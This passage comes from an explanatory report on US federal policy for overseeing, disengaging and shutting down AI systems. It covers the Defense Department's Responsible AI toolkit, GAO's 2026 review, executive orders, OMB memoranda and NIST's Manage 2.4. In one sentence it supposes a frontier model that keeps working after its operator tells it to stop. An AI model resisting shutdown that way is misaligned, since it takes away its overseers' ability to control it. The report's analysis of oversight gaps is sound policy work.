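| Development or purchase | Who is responsible and accountable if a purchased system goes wrong, and whether the budget covers monitoring |
| Deployment | Procedures for reporting incidents, responding to them and auditing the system |
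| Use | Continuous monitoring, and procedures to disengage, deactivate or roll back a misbehaving system |

The last item nearly repeats the 2020 principle, but the CDAO made two changes. The item requires procedures rather than an ability, so a written plan could satisfy it. The CDAO also added rolling back, which means restoring an earlier version of the software. If an update makes a translation program drop the word "not", the team can reinstall last month's version and the translators can keep working. Rolling back is often the most practical remedy for office software, but it doesn't help with a drone in mid-air.

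DoD's toolkit sends teams to a separate worksheet, the *responsibility flows questionnaire*, to settle who is responsible for what. One of its questions is "Who decides when to deactivate the system?" A team whose software flags suspicious radio traffic would have to name a person or a post. "The watch officer on duty" would be a much better answer than "the program office," because a watch officer is available to act if the software starts flagging ordinary traffic in the middle of the night. Nearby questions cover the procedure for rolling back to an earlier version, who makes that decision in an unusual case, and which situations would call for it.

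A team that answered all of these questions carefully would have a trigger, a remedy and a responsible person. This comes closer to a human override than the principle does, and it connects deactivation with accountability, which the department had put under separate principles.

The questionnaire asks whether the person designated to manage changes during development has the authority to "authorize and execute corrective actions" and full access to the system's inputs and outputs. It has no matching question about whoever decides on deactivation once the system is in the field. A watch officer, for example, may have the right to switch the software off but have to telephone a contractor who works office hours to get it done.

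The CDAO also does not ask anywhere in the testing stage whether the team has tried stopping the system. The DoD overview lists tests for performance, safety, security and maintainability, and for robustness against adversarial attack, human error and changes in the data. A tester could include a shutdown drill under "safety", but could also skip it and still complete every test on the list. Such drills reveal faults that paperwork does not. For example, the earlier version of a maintenance program might be unable to read a database that the new version has reformatted, and the team would discover this only by attempting a rollback.

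For the other half of the principle, detecting and avoiding unintended consequences, the CDAO gives a worked example. A project that detects and tracks objects could use tools for "competence estimation", which help determine whether a system is competent to judge the case in front of it. Take a camera program that identifies boats in a harbor:

1. One tool estimates how uncertain the program is about each answer. If it rates a boat as 55 percent likely to be a patrol craft and 45 percent likely to be a ferry, the answer deserves little trust.
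2. Another tool checks whether an image resembles the images in the training data. A thermal picture taken at night would fail this check if the program had learned only from daylight photographs.
3. The team decides what happens to doubtful cases, perhaps sending them to an analyst.

The CDAO claims only that these tools address "part of" the clause. A program can misjudge an ordinary-looking image with high confidence, and neither tool would reliably catch that. Both tools also only give warnings and don't provide a way to stop the program.

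The toolkit is voluntary and has no legal or policy authority. Teams should deal with some items, labeled "gate", before moving to the next stage, but projects may adapt the gates to their circumstances. The toolkit probably has the most influence over weapons, because Directive 3000.09 requires projects to show plans for consistency with the principles and with the 2022 plan, and the toolkit offers a way to produce the paperwork. In December 2024 the CDAO added a version for generative AI, announced in *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024).

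### What GAO found in October 2026

GAO published its review of Responsible AI on October 14, 2026, after a Senate committee report called for one. It surveyed ten components between June 12 and August 14, 2025, and asked each about one AI project, or "use case". Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on the review, lists the components: five armed services, three defense agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The use cases included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, meaning software that pursues a task through many steps with little supervision.

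The answers, as EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reported them, were mixed:

- Four respondents said that no requirements for their project matched the Responsible AI tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment. The other seven said that someone would.
- Six said their offices had identified operational risks, and four said they had not.
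- All ten components had taken at least one step to apply the governance tenet to their project. Nine had set up oversight bodies in guidance or begun to, and seven had taken steps toward oversight activities.

The figure on monitoring is the most relevant to "governable", and it is similar to what the Defense Innovation Unit had found in 2022. But an answer of "don't know" doesn't mean that a project had no monitoring plan, and the question was about future deployment. Projects at an early stage may not have needed a plan yet, and much the same could be true of the projects without matching requirements or identified risks.

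The four projects without matching requirements may still have an off switch, since an engineer can include one without having heard of the tenets. But the lack of requirements suggests that the process of turning the principle into tenets and then into requirements had not reached those projects, so if they do turn out to be governable, the department's program would have had little to do with it.

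Ten projects are also a small sample, and GAO cautioned that its results cannot show how common these problems are across the department. CDAO officials counted 378 use cases there in February 2026 and thought the true number was higher. None of the survey figures shows how many systems have a working stop mechanism.

GAO's findings about the organization don't depend on the sample. The CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorized posts as of February 2026, a figure that *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) also reported. Officials thought the division was unlikely to fill the rest while it was being restructured. In April 2026, almost four years after the plan came out, the CDAO's records showed 29 of the 64 lines of effort unfinished.

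The Responsible AI Working Council, where components are supposed to resolve common problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. GAO attributed the gap to competing work, including the generative AI toolkit. Officials from four components said they had difficulties during those months that collaboration could have helped with. Most of the survey took place during the gap, so the answers may show the program near its lowest point. The council has met since, but it has no charter that sets its responsibilities or how often it must meet.

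Bot Mutiny relays two survey comments about obstacles that more meetings would not remove. The Marine Corps respondent said Responsible AI tools were unavailable on classified systems. The Air Force respondent said companies' proprietary models came with too little information about their data, algorithms or characteristics. An operator who knows little about how a model works will find it harder to tell a malfunction from an odd but correct answer.

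### What it means that the tenets rest on a memorandum

Hicks's memorandum was binding, but an instruction would normally have set out the procedures, such as who writes the rollback plan, who checks it and by when. As things stand, the tenets give program managers no specific procedures to follow. The CDAO's role is more formally established, since a chartering directive gives it oversight of AI policy.

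A memorandum is also easy to supersede, while an instruction usually takes much longer to revise. The January 2026 AI strategy is a memorandum from the secretary, who outranks the deputy secretary. EconoTimes reported that the strategy directed the CDAO to bring existing AI policy guidance into line with it.

Still, the choice of document probably explains only part of the weak results. An instruction would not have filled seven empty posts or put tools on a classified network, but it would have given an auditor a definite requirement to hold the department to when those things did not happen.

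### The principles after January 2026, and the department's case

The 2020 principles still appear to be in force. In October 2026 GAO described Responsible AI, in the present tense, as the approach that implements them, and the public version of Directive 3000.09 still contains them. GAO recorded that the department's 2023 AI strategy superseded the 2018 one, but there is no public sign that anything has superseded the principles.

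The January strategy changed Responsible AI, the program built on the principles. The department is now to use models without usage-policy constraints that might limit lawful military applications. This removes some limits set by the companies that make the models, but it does not change the wording of "governable", so a model that accepts any lawful task still needs a way to be disengaged or deactivated.

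The department's main argument is speed. The 2022 plan already presented Responsible AI as a way to adopt AI faster, on the theory that people hesitate to use systems they don't trust. By that reasoning, a commander is more likely to approve a system with a tested off switch. The argument has some force, but it works only if the safeguards exist when the systems arrive, and the January strategy set new timelines for the systems.

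In August 2025 the department moved the CDAO, which had reported directly to the deputy secretary, under the under secretary for research and engineering. Some analysts warned that the change could bury the office's work. Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that it had instead let the office "move much more quickly" and concentrate on delivering capabilities. Officials gave the same restructuring as their reason for leaving Responsible AI posts empty, so both views could be right.

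The department agreed by email to both of GAO's recommendations, which were to charter the council and act on the division's staffing needs. Both remained open in late October, and GAO gave no completion date. The department's response to earlier GAO recommendations on defining its AI workforce gives some reason for caution. In August 2024 it promised to code work roles for that workforce by September 2026 and said it needed more money to finish. As of September 2025 it had given GAO no further update. In the new review, GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the department to act on the earlier AI recommendations.

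## Executive orders and budget-office rules for civilian agencies

President Trump issued Executive Order 13960, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government*, on December 3, 2020. It sets out nine principles for agencies' use of AI outside defense and national security. The Defense Department had adopted its own five principles about nine months earlier, but they do not bind civilian agencies. The order cites them as an earlier example but does not include "governable" among its nine.

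The order's clause on stopping a system comes under its seventh principle, "regularly monitored". Agencies "shall" ensure that their AI applications are regularly tested against the principles, but the clause on stopping them uses the weaker word "should". Mechanisms "should be maintained to supersede, disengage, or deactivate" applications whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use or with the order. NIST later reused the phrase "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" in its framework.

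That sentence doesn't specify who should maintain the mechanisms, though the agency is the obvious candidate. The word "should" is a bigger problem, because the order requires that agencies "shall adhere" to the principles, but this principle only recommends having a means of stopping AI. An agency without any such means would be in an awkward position but could argue that it had not broken the order.

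### What "supersede" adds

The Defense Department's principle already contained "disengage" and "deactivate", but the order added "supersede" without explaining what should replace what. It could mean a human override, in which a person's decision replaces the program's, as when a caseworker reads a claim the program rejected and approves it. It could also mean replacing a faulty program with a newer or simpler one, which would not require anyone to intervene in individual decisions.

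The wording slightly favors the reading in which an agency replaces the whole program, because the order refers to superseding "existing applications of AI", while the caseworker replaces only one result. This reading also suits civilian agencies, which often can't switch a program off without replacing it. If software that sorts disability claims goes wrong, people still need their payments, so an older program or clerks have to take over. On either reading, an agency needs only one of the three abilities, because the order joins them with "or".

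The civilian order's trigger for stopping a system is wider than the Defense Department's "unintended behavior". If a program selected tax returns for audit as its designers intended, but used medical records in a way that broke privacy law, the department's clause would not apply because the behavior was intended. The civilian order covers this case, because the first of its nine principles requires agencies to use AI lawfully.

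Accountability is a separate principle, as it was at the Defense Department. Agencies are accountable for safeguards and must monitor, audit and document compliance with them. Another principle requires agencies to define and assign human roles. Each agency had 30 days to name the officials who would coordinate the work, but the order did not make those officials answerable for any particular system.

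### Exemptions and a long timetable

The order does not apply to the Defense Department, to agencies wholly within the intelligence community, or to independent regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. It also exempts national security systems, research and development, and AI embedded in common commercial products such as word processors.

For everything else, agencies were to find and fix their problems in stages:

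1. Within 60 days, a council of federal chief information officers would publish a format for AI inventories.
2. Within another 180 days, and every year after that, each agency would list its non-classified, non-sensitive uses of AI.
3. Within 120 days of finishing the list, it would approve plans to bring each application into line with the order or retire it. It would also publish the list, as far as practicable.
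4. Within 180 days of approving the plans, it would "strive to implement" them, subject to existing resources.

The whole sequence could take 540 days, or until late May 2022. Even then, an agency that had tried and failed to comply did not have to switch anything off.

Many agencies had trouble with the inventory. A December 2023 GAO review recommended that the budget office issue AI guidance that federal law required. Biometric Update reported that, by GAO's count, 15 agencies needed to correct or complete their inventories and 12 were behind on governance duties. Some of the projects that agencies had listed did not involve AI.

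### The 2024 memorandum: comply or stop

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was much larger, with more than 100 requirements for federal agencies by GAO's count. It left the detailed rules for agencies' own use of AI to the Office of Management and Budget. Federal Budget IQ's *OMB Imposes Comprehensive AI Use, Procurement, and Risk Management Requirements* quotes the section that ordered the office to issue guidance. The office's director, Shalanda Young, signed the resulting memorandum, M-24-10, on March 28, 2024.

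*Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024) set minimum practices for "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's safety or rights. Unlike the 2020 order, the memorandum covered independent regulators and the Defense Department's AI outside national security systems. It exempted national security systems, which have separate rules, and excused the intelligence agencies from the minimum practices.

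Agencies had to follow the practices by December 1, 2024, or stop using the AI until they did. The 2020 order set no date for stopping and no clear consequence.

One of the practices combined ideas that the Defense Department had kept under separate principles. Agencies had to identify any decisions in which AI was not allowed to act without "additional human oversight, intervention, and accountability". Where a person could not practicably intervene at once, the AI needed "an appropriate fail-safe that minimizes the risk of significant harm". Young's footnote gives the example of a safety mechanism that must act immediately and automatically to prevent harm. For instance, software that shuts a gas valve in a federal building when it detects a leak cannot wait for an official's approval, but engineers could design the valve to close by itself if the software crashes.

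Young also required an agency to stop using an AI system "as soon as is practicable" if the system's risks to rights or safety rose above an acceptable level and the agency could not reduce them enough. Agencies could decide how to shut a system down without seriously disrupting essential services.

Members of the public could also opt out of rights-impacting AI in favor of a human alternative, where practicable. This amounts to disengaging the AI from one person's case while it keeps processing the rest. Agencies did not have to offer this option for AI used solely to detect fraud or investigate crimes.

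An agency that could not meet the deadline could ask the budget office for an extension of up to one year. It could also waive a practice if its chief AI officer determined in writing that following the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer could not delegate this decision and had to report each waiver to the budget office within 30 days. The agency also had to publish a summary where the law allowed.

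### The 2025 replacement

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which, according to Fortune (2025), called for a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's order and the suspension of whatever conflicted with the new policy. Young's memorandum, issued under Biden's order, remained in effect until April 3, when her successor, Russell Vought, replaced it with memorandum M-25-21.

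The deadline for agencies to comply or stop using the AI had therefore been in force for only four months when *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) gave them 365 days to document their compliance with a new set of practices. In effect, agencies could keep running AI that met neither the old practices nor the new ones until April 3, 2026.

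The 2020 order stayed in force throughout. Vought told agencies to follow it in keeping their AI trustworthy, secure and accountable, and a July 2025 White House order on buying AI also builds on it. The 2020 order's phrase "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" is therefore still policy for civilian agencies, but the minimum practices in the two memorandums do not repeat it.

Vought kept most of Young's practices, including the requirement for "oversight, intervention, and accountability", which now had to be "suitable" for the use. The important change is that agencies must provide an appropriate fail-safe only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices".

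Young's memorandum required a fail-safe when human intervention was impracticable, whereas Vought's drops the requirement when the fail-safe itself is impracticable. In the gas valve example, nobody can step in fast enough, so in 2024 the agency needed a fail-safe or a waiver. In 2025 it could omit the fail-safe by arguing that one would be impracticable, or perhaps that its existing practices had never included one. The qualifier about existing practices is more troubling, because it lets an agency's past practices set the standard for its new systems.

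The 2025 wording is broader in one way, since it applies to all high-impact AI and not only to cases where people can't intervene in time. Vought also strengthened accountability by requiring the individual who accepts the risk to sign the impact assessment, which Young's list did not require. But the minimum practices no longer include the public's general right to opt out.

| | Order 13960 (2020) | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
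|---|---|---|---|
| Ability required | Supersede, disengage or deactivate | Human intervention in decisions the agency identifies, or a fail-safe where that is impracticable | "Suitable" human intervention, and a fail-safe |
| Main qualifier | "Should" | "Appropriate" | "When practicable and consistent with existing agency practices" |
| Systems covered | Most civilian AI | Safety-impacting or rights-impacting AI | High-impact AI |
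| Deadline to comply or stop | None | December 1, 2024 | April 3, 2026 |
| If a system falls short | Plan to fix or retire it | Stop until it complies | "Safely discontinue" it |
| Exceptions | Limits on resources | Extensions and waivers | Waivers and pilots |

Whether an agency must discontinue an AI system depends mostly on whether the agency has followed the practices, not on how the system behaves. A translation program that makes no mistakes has to stop if nobody has assessed its impact. An inspector can check for a missing assessment much more easily than for "unintended behavior". Vought's overview does address behavior, requiring agencies to have a plan to discontinue high-impact AI that is not performing "at an appropriate level" and to stop using it if they cannot properly reduce the risk. Neither memorandum defines "appropriate".

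### Deciding which systems count

The minimum practices apply only to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Vought lists 15 categories that agencies should presume are high-impact, including medical diagnosis, crime forecasting and the movements of dangerous robots.

Vought made it easier for an agency to rebut the presumption. Under Young's memorandum, only the chief AI officer could do so, after a documented risk assessment, and had to report the decision to the budget office within 30 days. Now another official can make the determination and notify the chief AI officer in writing, and the budget office receives the determination on request.

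FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* found that high-impact uses made up 12 percent of the 2025 inventory, compared with roughly 16 percent for the two older categories the year before. Agencies labeled 110 uses "presumed high-impact but determined not". Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution said many agencies reasoned that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision, a test she considers "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, preferred to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all, because that is much easier to determine.

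The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, encouraged the narrow reading in August 2026. Its guidance, described in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), concluded that AI used to evaluate job applicants is usually not high-impact. The office argued that when an official independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's work, the official's review justifies the decision.

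That description fits a careful official, but one with 400 applications and an afternoon to review them may simply accept the program's ranking. The minimum practices include operator training and monitoring of results, both of which would help show whether human review is real. Under the personnel office's reasoning, an agency can avoid those checks by asserting that the review is already real. Vought had written that AI can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. The personnel office acknowledged this and said it was relying on the independent review, not on a human's presence alone. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed clearer instructions in general but objected that such tools could strongly influence who gets hired.

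### What agencies reported

The public evidence comes mainly from the annual inventories. Agencies individually reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Part of the growth came from better reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, largely because it began to include research projects. But actual use was clearly rising too. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) had already found that generative AI uses at 11 agencies grew from 32 to 282 in one year.

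Agencies must answer nine questions about risk management for each high-impact use they have fully deployed. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) includes a multiple-choice question on whether the system has an "appropriate fail-safe" against significant harm. The form has no question about what the fail-safe does, who can trigger it or whether anyone has tried it. An agency may withhold a use from the public version for legal reasons, but not to avoid embarrassment.

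After the April 2026 deadline, FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had complied. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes very different answers:

- The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in all nine fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment.
- The Labor Department said that it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. It listed one high-impact use.
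- NASA said its single high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the independent review was incomplete.
- The Energy Department reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact.
- The departments of Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security had not posted updates.

Agencies hardly used waivers. The Energy Department published one of the few, which excused a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. The department listed that tool as not high-impact, so it apparently didn't need a waiver. The scarcity of waivers is weak evidence that agencies were following the practices, because a waiver requires a written risk assessment and a public justification, and reclassifying a system as not high-impact is less work.

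The Department of Homeland Security, which has more than 50 high-impact AI uses, changed one system's status without visibly changing the system. In January 2026, FedScoop reported that the department's immigration enforcement agency, ICE, was already using a face recognition app, Mobile Fortify, although the impact assessment was unfinished. The department updated its AI inventory in July, more than three months late. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the department generally filled in the missing risk management fields, but it also moved an ICE license plate reader back to "pilot" and deleted the information on its safeguards. The reader had been operational since September 2025, and the department gave no reason for the change. Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration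 and the chief AI officer certifies them.

The department also retired four tools. One was ICE's "Hurricane Score", in use since 2019, which rated noncitizens with pending cases from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. It is unclear whether the deadline played a part in this. Wirtschafter guessed that the tool had not helped much.

Some agencies were further behind. GAO found that the Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 through 2024, even though Congress had by then written the requirement into law. The agency posted its first in March 2026, with seven uses in early development, according to MeriTalk. The SBA's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (2024), written in response to Young's memorandum, has been on its website since at least October 2024, more than a year before it posted an inventory.

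Agencies report all of this themselves, and Brookings cautions that some offices are unsure what to report and in how much detail. The deadline pushed several agencies to document their safeguards, and it probably took a few systems out of service, but nobody outside the agencies can tell how many of the fail-safes work.

### The June 2026 order on frontier models

The rules so far apply to AI that agencies use. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which concerns the companies that build the most capable models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) does not require those companies or the government to stop or override an AI system.

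The order deals mainly with cybersecurity. It directs officials to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. The same section cannot be used to authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

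If officials test a model during those 30 days and find that it keeps working after its operator tells it to stop, they can raise this with the developer, but the order gives them no power to delay the release. They might not find the problem at all, because the required measurements cover cyber capabilities and not whether a model stops when told to.

The order does tell the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That provision holds people accountable after they misuse a model, but it does not apply to a developer whose model cannot be stopped.

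The White House issued another order on September 29, on "super intelligence", together with an industry accord. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

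## The NIST framework: from governable systems to governing organizations

The executive order's phrase "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" reappeared in January 2023 in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which gives companies as well as agencies a voluntary method for managing the risks of AI in any sector. In a 2020 statute, Congress had directed NIST to produce the framework, and NIST took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts.

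"Governable" is not among the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in the framework, which include being safe, reliable and accountable. The related verb is there, however, as the name of the first of four functions, or groups of activities. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lays them out. Suppose a hospital uses a program that warns nurses when a patient may be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection:

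- **Govern** covers policies, roles, training and culture. The hospital decides who answers for the program and how it will set limits on risk.
- **Map** establishes what the system is for and whom it could harm. The hospital records that the program is meant for adults and not for children.
- **Measure** covers testing and monitoring. Staff compare the program's warnings with the patients who actually developed sepsis.
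- **Manage** covers acting on the results. If the program starts to miss cases, the hospital may restrict it, fix it or switch it off.

NIST expects most users to put Govern in place first, continue with Map, and then repeat the process for as long as the system exists. The four functions contain 72 short statements, called subcategories, each describing an outcome an organization should reach.

### What gets governed

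The Defense Department's principle uses "governable" to describe an AI system, whereas NIST's first function, Govern, is about how an organization governs risk and the work of its own staff. Its 19 subcategories cover matters such as inventories, suppliers and staff training. They also include clear, documented roles and lines of communication, and executive responsibility for decisions about risk. None calls for a machine to have a particular control.

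This is closest to accountability, one of the three readings of "governable", but NIST did not present Govern as a definition of the older word. It had a good reason to start with organizations, because it wrote for every sector and every kind of AI, and it holds that AI risk depends partly on who operates a system and in what setting. The same text-writing program might draft party invitations in an office and discharge instructions in a hospital, so an engineer could not tell from the software alone how quickly someone needs to be able to stop it.

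### Manage 2.4 and the 2020 order

The duty to be able to stop a system survives under the fourth function, in the subcategory numbered Manage 2.4. NIST took over much of the order's wording:

| | Executive Order 13960 (2020) | Manage 2.4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms | "should be maintained" | "are in place and applied" |
| People | Not mentioned in this clause | "responsibilities are assigned and understood" |
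| Action | "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" | The same words |
| Object | "existing applications of AI" | "AI systems" |
| Trigger | Performance or outcomes inconsistent with intended use or with the order | Performance or outcomes inconsistent with intended use |

The added words about responsibilities matter most. Under them, an off switch does not satisfy Manage 2.4 if nobody knows whose job it is to use it. The Defense Department, NATO and the order had all kept accountability separate from the ability to stop a system. NIST put the two in one sentence, more than a year before the budget office's 2024 memorandum required intervention and accountability together.

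"Applied" is a smaller improvement. It suggests that the organization does stop systems that go wrong, not just that it has a mechanism for doing so, which could go unused for years.

Manage 2.4 has a narrower trigger than the order because NIST had to drop "or this order", which would have meant nothing to a private company. The tax-audit program that works as intended but breaks privacy law would therefore fall under the order's clause but not under Manage 2.4 read by itself. As in the order, any one of the three actions is enough.

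### Shutdown and oversight elsewhere in the framework

NIST comes closest to the Defense Department's meaning of "governable" in its discussion of the "safe" characteristic. It lists, among practical approaches to safety, the ability to "shut down, modify, or have human intervention into systems" that deviate from intended or expected functionality. This is control over the machine itself, and the word "expected" widens the circumstances in which people can use it. If the sepsis program flagged half the patients on a ward during an outbreak, it might be working as intended, but the result would still be unexpected enough for someone to step in.

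NIST writes only that such approaches "often relate to" these abilities, though, and does not tell anyone to build them. It is firmer about systems with unacceptable risks, for example where severe harm is already occurring. Their development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organization can sufficiently manage the risks. NIST does not prescribe how much risk is acceptable. Where no law or industry standard sets a limit, the organization sets its own.

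The items on human oversight are scattered across the functions in NIST's core text:

- Govern 3.2 calls for policies that define and distinguish people's roles in working with AI and overseeing it.
- Map 3.4 covers the proficiency of operators, and Map 3.5 the processes for human oversight.
- Manage 4.1 includes "appeal and override" in the plans for monitoring a system after deployment.

The last item would let a doctor reject a sepsis warning, or a patient's family challenge a decision based on one. It doesn't require that a person be able to override every system at any moment. Measure 2.6 adds that the system itself must be able to "fail safely", particularly outside the conditions it can handle. The safety metrics under that item include response times for failures, which an inspector could measure.

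### What the playbook suggests

NIST also publishes an online playbook with suggestions for each subcategory. It describes the playbook as "neither a checklist nor set of steps", and users may use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

The 2020 order left "supersede" ambiguous. NIST's page on the fourth function, *Manage*, explains it as bypassing, which means routing work around the system or one of its components. An organization may need to bypass or deactivate a system when it reaches the end of its life, when its risks exceed the organization's limits, or when the organization lacks the capacity to fix it. It may also need to do so when the available fixes would not meet legal or other standards, or would come too late. The legal condition partly restores the part of the order's trigger that Manage 2.4 omitted.

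NIST then suggests eight actions. In the hospital, they might work like this:

1. Review the bypass procedures regularly, including any backup. The hospital checks that nurses can still score patients on paper.
2. Review the thresholds for a bypass or shutdown. The hospital might choose three missed cases in a month.
3. Work out what else depends on the system. The pharmacy may be using the warnings to decide how many antibiotics to stock.
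4. Apply protocols, resources and metrics to the decision. After the third missed case, a senior doctor follows the protocol and takes the program out of use.
5. Preserve material for forensic, regulatory and legal review, such as logs and the version of the software that failed.
6. Find the root cause, and review how the bypass or shutdown went.
7. Retire and preserve any component that nobody can update well enough to return to service.
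8. Set criteria for redeploying updated components, so that pressure to resume doesn't settle the matter.

This is much more useful than the single sentence it explains, especially on what happens before and after a shutdown. Few of the earlier texts covered what should replace a shut-down system or when that system may return to use.

None of the eight actions involves testing the shutdown before an emergency. The sixth comes closest, but the hospital would learn from it only after a real failure. Under Manage 2.3, which concerns previously unknown risks, NIST does suggest verifying contingency processes, including those for deactivating systems. A careful organization might run a drill to verify them, while another might only check that they are written down.

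### Whether a property of machines became paperwork

A critic could say that the framework turned a demand on machines into paperwork, and the text gives this some support. In 15 of the 18 subcategories under Map, the outcome includes documenting something. The playbook's suggested records for Manage 2.4 cover roles, testing for errors and procedures for retiring a system, but not how long a shutdown takes or whether anyone has attempted one.

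But Manage 2.4 calls for mechanisms, and a document can't switch off a program. Measure 2.6 calls for a demonstration that the system is safe. The playbook also includes practical steps, and *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, lists the fourth action above among NIST's instructions. The framework therefore still addresses the AI system itself, though an organization that wants to produce only documents can find plenty of items to work on.

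Paperwork is also more useful than the criticism suggests for the kind of AI that most offices use. A hospital can nearly always switch off the sepsis program by disconnecting the computer it runs on. Deciding when to do so and what the nurses should do for the rest of the night is much harder, and a written plan helps with both. For an aircraft or an industrial robot, the physical means of stopping can be the difficult part, and a plan is of little use without it. NIST's emphasis on organizations therefore suits office software better than it suits the machines that worried the Defense Innovation Board.

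### Whether a stop needs someone with authority and training

One could argue in NIST's defense that a mechanism for stopping an AI system works only if someone has the authority and training to use it, and NIST seems to hold a similar view. Its second category under Govern calls for teams and individuals who are "empowered, responsible, and trained", and Manage 2.4 adds that they should understand their responsibilities.

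Taken literally, the claim is too strong, because some machines can stop without a person acting at the time. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a NIST proposal for guidance on AI in critical infrastructure, gives the example of autonomous robots and vehicles with "deterministic fail-safe controllers". Such a controller responds to a given fault in the same way every time, perhaps by cutting power to a robot's motors. People still have to choose which faults trigger it and decide when the robot may start again.

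The claim is much stronger for a trigger like "inconsistent with intended use", which often takes judgment to recognize. A nurse who doesn't know that the program was designed for adults may see nothing wrong when it gives a reassuring score for a child. Even a nurse who knows this may be unable to act if only the head of information technology can suspend the program.

Authority and training may not be enough either. A manager with both might hesitate to switch off a program if the hospital punishes delays and seldom traces harm back to software. NIST acknowledges that organizations need suitable roles, culture and incentives for risk management to work, and that using the framework alone will not provide them.

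Assigning responsibility is harder still when several organizations share a system. The hospital may have bought its program from a vendor that built it on another company's model. In May 2026 NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying responsibilities across developers, deployers and users as an area for future work, more than three years after NIST wrote that responsibilities should be "assigned and understood".

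"SI" in that title stands for "super intelligence", a term NIST is adopting in its communications under the executive order of September 29, 2026. It is mostly a new name for AI and does not imply that a system is smarter than people.

### How a voluntary text gains force

Although the framework is voluntary, others can attach consequences to ignoring Manage 2.4. The hospital could write the subcategory into its contract with the vendor and claim a breach if the vendor supplied no way to disable the program. A regulator could require the companies it supervises to follow the framework, and a state legislature could let a company cite compliance as a defense in court.

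Many organizations work from catalogues of controls, short requirements that an auditor can check one by one. NIST's wording can change when it is adapted into these controls. One entry, myctrl.tools' *AAT-15.2—Responsibility To Supersede, Deactivate and/or Disengage AI & Autonomous Technologies*, closely follows Manage 2.4 and links to the NIST framework. But NIST calls for mechanisms to stop AI systems, while the entry calls for mechanisms "to define the criteria and responsible party(ies)" for stopping them.

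If a customer's contract required this control, a supplier could arguably comply with a page that named a manager and listed some thresholds, even if the manager had no working way to turn the system off. The criticism about paperwork therefore applies more to the catalogue than to NIST's Manage 2.4. But the catalogue is stricter about criteria, which Manage 2.4 doesn't mention.

NIST's AI work may influence federal agencies through security controls. In a January 2026 interview covered in GovCIO Media's *NIST Explains What’s Next for Federal AI Standards*, Martin Stanley, who co-wrote the concept note, described overlays that adapt the controls in NIST's main security catalogue to AI. Agencies already use that catalogue, so an overlay fits into their existing reviews. But the overlays deal with threats specific to AI, and a system that is secure against attackers can still be hard to stop.

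Oversight can also gain force through bank examinations. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of AI. The framework covers human oversight, accountability and a bank's ability to contain and recover from failures, and it treats testing and audit as evidence that controls continue to work (OCC, 2026). Many of its controls are illustrative, but examiners can ask to see them. The office presents the framework as a supplement to banks' existing risk practices, so it is more a parallel to NIST's framework than a way of enforcing it.

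### The revision and the later guidance

In its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to revise the framework. According to the notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the revision is to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The notice describes a revised version as "in progress", and NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes the 2023 text as "being revised". By early December 2026 there was no public sign that NIST had finished. It plans to update the playbook only after the framework is revised.

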